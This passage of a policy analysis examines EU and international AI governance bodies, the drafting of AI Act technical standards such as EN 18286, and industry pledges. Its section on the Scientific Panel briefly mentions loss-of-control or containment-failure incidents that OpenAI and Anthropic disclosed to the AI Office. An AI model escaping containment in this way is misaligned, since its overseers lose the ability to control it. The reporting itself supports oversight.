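The Scientific Panel deals mostly with general-purpose models. Its 60 experts advise the AI Office on testing methods and on which models carry systemic risk, and they can help national authorities with difficult cases. Most work at universities, and others come from independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. All serve in a personal capacity. At least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU or of the associated countries Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, or of Switzerland if it counts under the membership rules. No country may have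 more than three experts on the panel.

Switzerland does not count because it is outside the European Economic Area, so the Panel's one Swiss expert falls within the remaining fifth, along with members from Canada, the United States and elsewhere.

The Panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office about a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lays down the procedure, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) summarises the grounds:

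1. The Panel may prepare an alert on its own initiative. It needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk.
2. A simple majority must approve the alert, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The alert must name a contact at the provider and give the relevant facts and the Panel's reasons.
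3. The AI Office has two weeks to process the alert. If it asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the information arrives.
4. The Office decides whether to demand information, evaluate the model or require the provider to act. If it chooses none of these, it must close the alert.
5. Before taking any such measure, the Office informs the AI Board. The Panel's secretariat then appoints three experts to advise the Commission on it.

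The Office must therefore decide how to respond to an alert, though it may decide to do nothing. The regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses to request documents on the Panel's behalf, but states no such duty for closing an alert.

The Panel also has trouble getting evidence. It cannot demand documents from a company directly. An expert on the Panel, backed by at least a third of the members, can ask the Commission to demand them, and the AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. Only the three experts assigned to the task may then see the documents, so other members may have to vote on an alert without reading the evidence, relying on the colleagues who have.

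The rules on pay favour work that the AI Office wants. Experts are paid for tasks the Office requests, but the regulation provides no pay for alerts they prepare on their own initiative, so they would have to write these in their spare time. The Office also runs the Panel's secretariat jointly with the Commission's research service, and the Panel needs the secretariat's agreement to its rules of procedure. The Panel can still issue an alert that the Office would rather not receive.

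Panel members may not work for a provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish their interests. The ban covers only their term of office, so former employees can join, and Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, is a member. So are Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Code's safety chapter. Their knowledge of the text is valuable, but they may find it harder than an outsider to tell the Office that a provision they drafted doesn't work.

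The AI Office used the Panel's advice within six months of the Panel's appointment. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that, after the special meeting on 9 October, the Panel contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their loss-of-control incidents. The Commission has not identified which questions came from the Panel, so outsiders can't tell how much it contributed. There is still better evidence that the Panel's advice is used than that the Forum's is.

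An alert would have added little here because the companies had disclosed the incidents themselves. It would be more useful when a provider has missed a danger or kept quiet about it.

### The US consortium

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary guidance but does not regulate AI companies. In February 2024 it launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium to support the government's new AI Safety Institute. The consortium began with more than 200 members, including developers, universities and civil society organisations.

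Members of the U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium work on shared technical problems under a research agreement with NIST. The consortium had more than 290 members by December 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. At the meeting, members presented a template companies could use to report voluntarily on how they manage generative AI risks. They also presented findings on how to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and on safeguards against misuse.

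Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and in March NIST sent consortium members a revised agreement that removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, Biometric Update reported. His administration then renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The consortium kept its old name until 29 May 2026, when it became the NIST AI Consortium.

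Its new aims include promoting the use of American AI, but it has not abandoned safety work. One of its six task groups will work on assessing AI risks, and NIST is restarting the group on chemical and biological security, which implies that this work had stopped. NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" only in August 2026, which suggests that much of the rest had slowed too.

It is hard to say what the consortium achieved before that. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had not publicly shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is slightly too harsh, given NIST's account of the 2024 plenary, but an outsider cannot trace a member's proposal to a finished document.

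The consortium may produce more visible results because one task group will prepare "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST passes on to private standards bodies. In July 2026 NIST published a zero draft on how companies should document their AI for the public. The revived task groups could have contributed little to that version, because it came out before the consortium was due to resume.

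Any organisation with relevant technical abilities, including a foreign one, can apply to join the NIST consortium, and NIST admits suitable applicants in the order they apply. The consortium has no equivalent of the EU rule on balancing commercial and non-commercial interests. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* gives a standard statement that members may make about the consortium and adds: "Any further public statements should not be made." Members must get clearance from NIST before publishing an opinion piece.

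A company can easily accept that, but a campaign group often relies mainly on public criticism for its influence, so it could lose more than it gains by joining.

The EU's bodies are harder to redirect in this way because a statute establishes them. Although the Commission could leave the Forum's seats empty for months, it could not remove fundamental rights from the Act by sending members a new agreement.

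### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Membership is for companies that develop the most advanced models and show a commitment to safety. Academics and civil society can take part in some of its work but cannot become members, so the regulated companies run the consortium themselves.

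The organisation publishes papers on subjects such as testing for dangerous capabilities and outside assessment. Its founders and philanthropic donors also created a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. In 2025 the member companies agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. This could be valuable because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. But the exchange is confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how much the companies share.

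The papers could affect regulation through the Code, which ties best practice to what providers accept. A joint paper by several providers is therefore good evidence of what the Code requires. Even if the AI Office did not adopt the paper, a company could cite it to defend its own tests, and the Office would then need a reason to ask for more.

A joint paper by AI companies is more useful if it spreads a demanding method from one company to the others than if the companies can agree only on what the least careful of them already does.

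### The international network of AI institutes

Governments have their own network, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. MeriTalk's *State, Commerce Launch International Network on AI Safety* lists the initial members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, which was the first chair. Companies and civil society organisations cannot be members. According to NIST, the network planned to work on safety research, testing practices, common ways of interpreting test results, and including more countries.

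Its main products are joint tests. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, multilingual ability and its tendency to make things up when answering from a given text. Small differences in method changed the results, so two regulators using slightly different methods could test the same model and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake.

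Singapore led a second exercise on how well safeguards work in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. A third, in 2025, covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity in AI agents. Agents are harder to test than chatbots because testers have to follow a whole chain of actions, and a model may reach a harmless result by a dangerous route.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name as the US government had done with its own institute.

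No regulator has yet based a published decision against a provider on these tests. The AI Office is the most likely to do so first, since the EU belongs to the network and the Act lets the Office evaluate models itself. If a company challenged a decision, the Office could more easily defend methods that other governments had already tried than methods it had invented for the case.

| Body | Who may join | What it has produced | Use by a regulator |
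|---|---|---|---|
| EU Advisory Forum | Organisations and experts that the Commission selects, plus five permanent members | Rules of procedure and first discussions on agents and companions | None documented by November 2026 |
| EU Scientific Panel | Up to 60 independent experts | Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, in the AI Office's information requests |
| NIST AI Consortium | Organisations with relevant technical abilities | A reporting template and findings on testing and safeguards | Hard to trace, and NIST itself is not a regulator |
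| Frontier Model Forum | Developers of the most advanced models | Technical papers, a research fund and an information-sharing agreement | Hard to trace, but its papers could inform best practice under the Code |
| International network | Governments | Joint tests and lessons on method | No published decision against a provider |

### Do these bodies give civil society influence?

ECNL describes the Advisory Forum as the only formal body in which civil society has a mandated role in guiding how the AI Act is applied. A seat gives civil society members an opportunity to influence this work, but showing that they had influence would require an example of a text that changed because of their advice.

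None of the five bodies offers a clear example so far. The Forum is too new, and was still choosing its topics in November. The US consortium has published too little to check. Civil society organisations are not members of the Frontier Model Forum or the international network. Some of the Scientific Panel's experts work for such organisations but do not represent them. The questions those experts helped to write were about containment failures, which a company-funded expert might also have asked about.

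Civil society got some of what it wanted on fundamental rights in the Code by relying on public protest and MEPs rather than on an advisory body.

The Forum's rules of procedure offer a first small test of its usefulness. Before the Forum adopted them, ECNL sent the Commission recommendations for the rules on behalf of a group of rights organisations and researchers. If the rules on voting and subgroups follow those recommendations, the group will have got rules it asked for, and these will affect all the Forum's later advice. A better test will come if the Forum gives an opinion on AI agents and the Commission then publishes guidance on them.

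A shortage of staff time is one obstacle for campaign groups, as it was during the drafting of the Code, because the Commission lists the Forum in its register of expert groups and does not normally pay members of such groups for their work. Plenary meetings cannot make up for this shortage. If all 174 members spoke once during a six-hour meeting, each would have about two minutes. Most of the work will therefore happen in the subgroups, where attendance depends on having staff available.

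The Commission also has considerable control over the agenda. The Forum gives opinions at the request of the Commission or the AI Board, and the AI Office proposed the topics in November. Agents and companions are important subjects, and members could discuss what else the Forum should do. But a rights group that wanted an opinion on the planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, would first have to persuade the Commission or the Board to request one. The annual report may be a way around this, because the Forum must publish it even if the contents are unwelcome.

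The Commission's lack of a duty to respond to the Forum seems to be the most serious weakness, and the easiest to fix. The Commission can ignore the Forum's opinions without explaining why. Even when the Act requires it to consult the Forum on requests for standards, it does not have to follow the advice. US law on air pollution is stricter. The Environmental Protection Agency has to explain any important differences between an air quality standard it proposes and its scientific committee's recommendations.

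A similar rule for the Forum would take some of the AI Office's limited time. The Commission could apply it only to formal opinions of the whole Forum, which will probably issue only a few each year. The Commission could still reject them, but members and journalists could see which advice it had rejected and judge its reasons.

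## Technical standards bodies

For products such as toys and lifts, the EU leaves the technical detail to private standards bodies. Under the New Approach, which dates from 1985, EU law sets only essential requirements, and European standards explain how to meet them. A law might say that toys must be safe for small children, and a standard would describe the test for loose parts. Manufacturers may prove safety another way. In practice, the standard can be the only way to show compliance, as the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission in September 2025 (the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

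The AI Act applies this method to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Writing standards for these systems is harder than writing them for toys because the Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) compares the task with food safety, where experts can set a maximum lead content and a laboratory can measure it, and considers similar limits unlikely for AI. The Act requires the risk that remains after safeguards to be "acceptable", and a standard may have to specify to whom. If recruitment software wrongly rejects slightly more older applicants than younger ones, engineers can measure the difference, but the decision whether to tolerate it is partly political.

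The job of drafting the standards went to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany. These bodies vote on the drafts and appoint the experts who write them. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts for their time.

### One standard from request to citation

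The quality management standard, EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft), was the first AI Act standard to complete the procedure.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk systems by 30 April 2025 |
| 23 June 2025 | It replaces the request to match the final Act, with a new deadline of 31 August 2025 |
| 30 October 2025 | The public enquiry on the draft opens |
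| 11 June 2026 | The formal vote closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 14 October 2026 | The Official Journal publishes its reference |

Standards bodies can refuse a request from the European Commission, but according to Pouget and colleagues they usually accept, even when they doubt they can meet the deadline. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten subjects for standards, from risk management to cybersecurity. The ninth is quality management, meaning the procedures by which a company controls how it designs, tests and monitors its products. Article 17 of the AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have such procedures, and the Commission wanted the standard to cover the whole article.

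The Commission ruled out having JTC 21 adopt ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on managing AI within an organisation, because it treats risk differently from the Act. Adopting it could have saved time. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission explained that risk in the ISO sense is risk to the organisation, while risk under the Act is risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If recruitment software discriminates against women, for example, the ISO risk is that the company gets sued or loses customers, while the risk under the Act is that women lose job opportunities.

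A JTC 21 working group therefore wrote a new text. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, points out that the draft bases "quality" on compliance and the protection of people instead of customer satisfaction. This matters because an employer may be satisfied with software that treats applicants unlawfully.

*Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard sold by the retailer iTeh Standards, covers management responsibility, staff competence, data, suppliers, changes to a system and the reporting of serious incidents. An annex describes how to consult affected people about their fundamental rights, but it is labelled "informative", meaning it is guidance and not a requirement.

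During the enquiry, national bodies collected public comments and voted on the draft. CMS gives 27 December 2025 as the closing date, while the software vendor Lumenova AI (2025) gives 22 January 2026. Both dates could be right if the first was the deadline for the public and the second was the deadline for national bodies, which need time to turn public comments into a position. In that case, the public had about eight weeks to comment.

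After an enquiry, the working group revises the text. It can reject comments. It can also drop a passage that countries cannot agree on, which may leave part of the law uncovered. The national bodies then accept or reject the revised text in a formal vote. The drafters have a reason to take objections seriously, because a country they ignored can vote against the text.

The Commission then checks the standard against the Act and its own request. Under a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, requirements must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests must be reproducible. One criterion is that requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. A quality-management standard fits that criterion poorly, but Article 17 itself regulates how the company works, which may be why the Commission accepted EN 18286. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC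 standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records the publication of the reference on 14 October, almost three and a half years after the first request.

### What the presumption gives a company

Without a standard, a company that sells recruitment software would have to design its quality system from the text of Article 17 and persuade an authority that it was good enough. If the company follows EN 18286, it can cite the standard's clauses, and an authority that disagrees has to show what is wrong. The company can also plan its spending and answer customers' questions more easily.

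The presumption applies only if the company follows the standard, and only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. An annex to each standard matches its clauses to the Act's requirements and must list any gaps. To show that its software is accurate or that its training data are suitable, the company needs other standards or its own evidence, because EN 18286 does not cover those requirements.

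The law is also unclear about whether following EN 18286 gives a company a presumption of conformity with Article 17, the duty the standard covers. The European Union's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* grants a presumption to companies that follow a standard for high-risk systems. Read literally, it covers only Section 2 of the chapter on these systems, and Article 17 is in Section 3. However, a later paragraph of Article 40 refers to a presumption for both sections, and the Commission requested and cited the standard on the understanding that it supports Article 17. Although the legislators could have avoided the doubt by amending one line, a court would probably accept the broader reading, since the citation would otherwise have little effect.

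EN 18286 has little practical benefit for now because the duty does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, though companies can start building their quality systems around it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", which is an exaggeration for one standard out of a planned set.

### Why the standards were late

The original deadline of 30 April 2025 was never realistic. In August 2024 the chair of JTC 21 expected to finish at the end of 2025, and in September CEN and CENELEC told the Commission that the work was significantly delayed. By May 2025, media reports on an internal timetable indicated that most standards would arrive after the high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026.

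In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards and found faults in how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. Yet the Commission's new request in June set a deadline only ten weeks away, with no automatic consequences for missing it.

Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and follows the committee's work closely, says the standards are delayed because they are complex, the standards bodies have limited resources, and an unusually large and diverse committee has to reach consensus. Smith adds that the Commission asked for standards on subjects where no accepted practice existed. A standards committee normally writes down what good engineers already do, but this one had to work out some practices for the first time.

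Delays are common in EU standardisation even without these difficulties. The revision of the European cement standard has taken more than a decade. Radio equipment manufacturers had no harmonised standards for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025. Without a standard, they could not rely on their own assessments, so nearly all had to plan for costly assessments by outside bodies.

### The shortcut of October 2025

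In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes. A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive the texts "for information and final comments". If the enquiry on a draft was positive, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote.

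Members of the committee objected. Smith reported in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* that the committee's experts had heated debates about working methods, participation rules and governance. He saw a conflict between meeting the August 2026 deadline and producing sound standards with broad support.

CEN and CENELEC defended the measures as temporary and pointed to the urgent demand for standards that support the Act. They said that they had consulted their institutional partners and the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment, and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone.

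The small drafting group seems defensible, since a few people can finish a document faster than a few hundred and the working groups still see the result. Skipping the vote is riskier because CEN and CENELEC then address comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. A consumer group could find a mistake, convince several countries of it, and still see it published. The countries would also lose the chance to reject a text that ignored their objections. The Commission could refuse to cite a faulty standard, but that would bring back the delay the shortcut was supposed to prevent.

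EN 18286 went through a formal vote, which closed less than five months after the enquiry ended. Skipping the vote would therefore have saved a few months at most, on a standard that took more than three years.

### The postponement of the high-risk rules

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council responded to the delay by postponing the rules for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027. They also postponed the rules for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery, from August 2027 to August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives another reason for the change in its recitals, that member states had been slow to set up their authorities and the bodies that assess products.

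Without the postponement, companies would have had to comply with broad legal requirements that had almost no official explanation. Small companies would have suffered most because they cannot easily pay lawyers and engineers to work out their own methods of complying. But people who apply for jobs or loans have to wait up to 16 months longer for the Act's protection.

The postponement also sets an awkward precedent. If a law is postponed until its standards are ready, the people who write the standards can delay the law, and many of them work for companies that would have to comply with it. There is no evidence that anyone in JTC 21 stalled on purpose, and the reasons Smith gives explain the delay well enough, but the incentive to stall will remain the next time a law depends on standards.

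The Commission could instead have written common specifications itself. In February 2026 it told the Ombudswoman that it did not plan to, because it valued the expertise and consensus behind standards, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Writing common specifications would have required technical staff, and the AI Office does not have many. It would also have shown the standards bodies that the Commission could manage without their help.

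### Where the standards stand

EN 18286 is the only standard in the set with a documented citation in the Official Journal by early December 2026. The draft logging standard had probably reached its enquiry by summer 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) contains a Slovenian edition of that draft from July 2026, and the Slovenian edition of prEN 18286 was dated about two months after the enquiry on prEN 18286 opened.

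| Subject requested | Document | Latest documented stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft in circulation, July 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Working draft, October 2025 |
| Accuracy | Draft European standard | Draft with metrics and methods but no minimum level |
| Data, transparency, human oversight, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment | One or more standards on each subject | In preparation, with no documented citation |

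Pouget and colleagues thought companies should ideally have the standards about a year before the rules apply. Under the new dates, that means December 2026 for the first group of systems, which is also when CEN and CENELEC's promised delivery period ends. Most of the standards seem likely to miss that date. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend it or write a third one.

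### No standards yet for general-purpose models

None of the ten subjects concerns general-purpose models. Article 40 allows standards for them, and a provider that followed one would get the same presumption of conformity as a maker of recruitment software. *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the Commission wanted to test the Code of Practice first and base standards on the experience. It said companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030. That date is plausible, because if the Commission requested a standard at the start of 2027 and the process took as long as it did for EN 18286, the standard would be cited in mid-2030.

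Whether the Commission may wait that long is debatable. Article 40 requires it to request standards "without undue delay", but adds "as applicable" for general-purpose models. The Commission can argue that these words let it choose when to make the request. A provider that wants a standard could answer that the duties have applied since August 2025, and that several more years would be an undue delay.

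Much of the burden of not having a standard falls on providers. A company that follows the Code still has to convince the AI Office that it complies with the Act, and could spend years disputing a word like "appropriate". If it followed a cited standard instead, the Office would have to show that it didn't comply. The lack of a standard may hurt smaller providers more than OpenAI or Google, which can afford specialists and talk to the Office regularly.

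The delay in setting standards probably benefits the public, at least for now. Advanced models change so quickly that a standard begun in 2023 would have missed much of what makes today's AI agents dangerous. A weak standard would also be worse than a weak code, because the presumption of conformity would protect companies that met it.

Standards might also be less demanding than the Code. In its request for high-risk systems, the Commission defines the state of the art as what technology experts accept as good practice, which need not include the latest research, whereas the Code defines it as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. The Commission's definition suits recruitment software, but the most useful test for a model that can hack may be only a few months old. If the Commission used its usual definition in a request on general-purpose models, a provider could gain stronger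 legal protection than the Code offers for less demanding work.

The Code is useful as a trial for a standard only if the Commission learns from it. The AI Office could publish its findings on which of the Code's measures work, so that drafters have evidence to start from when the Commission eventually requests a standard. So far the AI Office has published little of this kind.

Article 40 also requires the Commission to request work on the energy use of high-risk systems and the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. The June 2025 request has no such item. The Commission may be planning a separate request, but waiting for experience with the Code does not explain the omission, since the Code contains little about efficiency.

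### International and American standards

Most international standards on AI come from a joint committee of ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. European standards bodies prefer to reuse them. World Trade Organization rules discourage countries from using their own standards to block imports, and a company that sells in many countries would rather follow one standard than several.

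This has worked only partly in AI. The Commission's request allows JTC 21 to build on an international standard if it is compatible with the Act's purpose, and ISO/IEC 42001 was not. Companies that already use it still benefit from that investment, because an annex to the draft of EN 18286 shows which clauses of the two standards correspond. An international draft on logging, ISO/IEC 24970, has been more useful. In late 2025, Smith reported in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that experts had agreed on the text and that a European ballot would follow within weeks.

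Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission whether relying on ISO would weaken public-interest groups, which have fewer representatives there than in JTC 21. The Commission replied that European experts had helped write some international standards with EU law in mind, and that it would assess every standard before citing it. That assessment protects against a standard that contradicts the Act, but less so against a lawful standard that is one-sided, because the Commission checks conformity with the law and leaves technical choices to the standards bodies.

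In the United States, private organisations also write most standards, and a 1995 law requires federal agencies to use them where practical. NIST contributes its zero drafts and a voluntary 2023 framework for managing AI risks. Publishing a standard there does not by itself create a presumption that companies following it comply with the law. US experts help write ISO standards, which CEN and CENELEC may adopt. A NIST text could reach EU law by that route, but only after European votes and the Commission's assessment.

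### Who sits on JTC 21

In December 2024, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory sent the Commission its figures on the committee's membership. It had identified 143 participants, of whom more than half came from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9% from civil society. In January 2025, the Commission acknowledged that industry was still in the majority, but said the committee had more than 200 registered experts. The group had therefore identified at most about 70% of them, and the percentages for the full committee could be different.

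Thirteen months later, the European Commission gave a different account in its reply to the Ombudswoman. Civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts, according to a questionnaire that a group within JTC 21 had sent out in March 2025.

The two counts may be compatible. A self-employed consultant could be classed as a consultancy in the campaigners' count and as an independent in the questionnaire, and a few dozen such people would be enough to change which group has the majority. The two counts may also have covered different people. Outsiders cannot resolve this because the results are on an internal platform that requires a login, and the Commission holds no official statistics.

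Even a correct count would be a poor measure of influence. CEN and CENELEC do not pay experts, so an engineer whose employer pays for the work can attend every meeting, while an academic may manage one a month. Some of the campaigners' other evidence is weaker. They asked whether Microsoft's hosting of a plenary meeting at its Dublin office in February 2024 was a conflict of interest, but Ireland's standards body had chosen the venue, and a university in Bath hosted the next plenary.

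The Commission argues that industry has to play a central part because standards need technical expertise and companies will use them. This reasoning holds for questions such as how to log a system's decisions, but it applies less to how much risk to job applicants is acceptable, because the applicants' representatives know at least as much about that as companies do.

### How civil society takes part

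EU law lets four organisations take part in standardisation without joining a national standards body, which often charges a fee. ANEC represents consumers, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) represents workers, ECOS represents environmental interests and Small Business Standards represents small companies. They cannot vote, because only national bodies can.

Small Business Standards leads the working group that wrote EN 18286 and is also responsible for risk management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in every working group and contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). ECOS mostly follows the work from a distance. Other participants include the children's rights organisation 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies.

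The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000 to help pay for all their work on standards, of which AI is only a small part. The Commission's evaluation found that these organisations still struggle with long procedures, the cost of taking part and a lack of specialist skills.

In January 2023 JTC 21 set up its Task Group Inclusiveness, which ETUC leads. The group meets monthly and reviews its public newsletter, the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which reached its twelfth edition in December 2025. The newsletter had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Ombudswoman. Readers can learn which standards are in progress and when an enquiry will open.

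They cannot learn what the drafts say before then, because experts may not reveal working drafts or the details of discussions. If the committee weakened a clause on discrimination, ANEC's expert could object in the meeting but could not publish the clause and call for public support. While the Code was being drafted, by contrast, civil society groups could quote each published draft and protest. Confidentiality lets experts change their minds without embarrassment, but it keeps campaign groups from applying public pressure, which is what they do best.

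### Two judgments on standards as law

Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have made this secrecy harder to defend. In the first, *James Elliott Construction* (October 2016), a builder had sued the supplier of crushed rock that damaged the floors of a building in Dublin. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret the harmonised standard for such rock. The Court of Justice said it could, because a harmonised standard is part of EU law once its reference is published in the Official Journal, even though a private body wrote it. The Court also pointed to the Commission's control over the process, including "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work.

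*Public.Resource.Org*, a March 2024 judgment of the EU Court of Justice, concerned public access to standards. Two non-profit organisations had asked the European Commission for free copies of four standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused because the standards bodies hold the copyright and sell the copies. The Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

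EN 18286 has had legal effect since its citation on 14 October 2026, so on this reasoning anyone should be able to get it from the Commission for free, although retailers also sell it. Free access helps a small company or a rejected job applicant find out what a provider should have done, but it comes too late for anyone who wanted to change the text.

The Court did not decide whether the public may also see drafts, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission reasonably argues that the ruling does not cover these documents because they are not law. But the ruling does not forbid publishing them, and the reasons for openness are arguably stronger while the public can still influence the result.

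### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission oversees JTC 21. It wanted the Commission to publish who the experts work for, have consultants disclose their clients, and release minutes and working documents. It also asked for a better balance of interests and proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

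Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. She began with the Commission's reply to the campaigners, in which it denied responsibility for the content of the standards and for how the standards bodies develop them. She found this difficult to reconcile with *James Elliott*.

The Commission changed its tone in February 2026. It accepted that it had a central role before, during and after drafting, while maintaining that technical content was a matter for the standards bodies. Its defence relied on several safeguards:

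- Seven officials follow JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the AI Office's unit for regulation and compliance.
- The Commission reviews drafts early and decides whether to cite the final standard.
- Anyone can comment during the public enquiry.
- Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard after its citation, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw it.

The Commission rejected the rules for expert groups. Those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider and leave the committee without much of its technical knowledge. The Commission also said that publishing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

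The argument about conflicts of interest is good, but it applies to only part of the request. JTC 21 could publish its experts' employers without excluding any of the experts. If data protection is the obstacle, JTC 21 could name the organisations without naming the people. The commercial argument applies to drafts, which a buyer might use instead of the finished standard, but hardly to a list of employers or an agenda.

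The Commission's response on access to documents was also weak. In 2025 it told the campaigners that it did not hold the agendas and minutes of the working group that wrote EN 18286. Yet the minutes go onto the committee's online platform, which five officials of the AI Office unit can access. The refusal may be legally correct, since CEN and CENELEC control the platform, and the campaigners did not ask for the refusal to be reviewed. The Commission can therefore read documents for its monitoring that the public cannot request from it.

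Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, saw the same gap. In April 2026 she thanked the Commission for a detailed and constructive response but asked for a meeting about transparency and the Commission's legal means of requiring more of it (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. Her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises the decision. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the content of standards meaningfully before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged it to use the means at its disposal to make the standards bodies more open, and made several suggestions. The news release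 two days later was headlined *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The finding on oversight seems right, because the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 and criticised JTC 21's drafts rather than approving whatever industry sent it. The Commission's record on openness is poorer, but the Ombudswoman cannot order it to do more and has no authority over private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC.

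A change in the law could achieve more. By early October 2026 the Commission had proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 one that governs European standardisation. Adach (2026) writes in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the proposal contains new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness and would create a chief standardisation officer. Her organisation, OpenForum Europe, promotes open-source software and welcomes the proposal, which would make it easier for open-source communities to take part. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, so JTC 21 will probably finish most of the high-risk standards under the old rules.

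## Pledges to governments and how some became law

Governments have collected pledges from AI developers since 2023, mostly because they had no statute to rely on. A government can get a pledge from a company within weeks, while a European standard can take years to write.

### How governments get promises

The host of the talks needs enough standing to attract chief executives. US presidents have hosted them at the White House, the British and South Korean governments at a summit, and King Charles III at a country house in Scotland. None of these hosts could force a company to promise anything. Companies come because they get good publicity and a say in the wording, and perhaps because they hope to avoid a stricter law. Governments get pledges to announce without needing a vote in the legislature.

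Governments and companies negotiate pledges mostly in private, and any company can withdraw, so a pledge is unlikely to contain much that the participants strongly oppose. Sometimes a company writes the pledge itself. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pitched the White House accord of September 2026 at a state dinner and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

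The public usually sees the text of a pledge only when it is final. The White House consulted 20 other governments about its 2023 commitments but held no public consultation on the wording. The European Commission ran a one-week public survey on the G7's guiding principles that year. Civil society representatives contributed to the King's principles, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). But the talks were confidential, so outsiders can't tell what those representatives asked for or whether they got it.

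A company that signs a pledge and then does nothing risks criticism and a worse relationship with officials. In the United States it also faces a small legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a false public promise may count as deception. But the promise would have to be specific enough to mislead someone, and many pledges are not.

### The White House commitments of 2023

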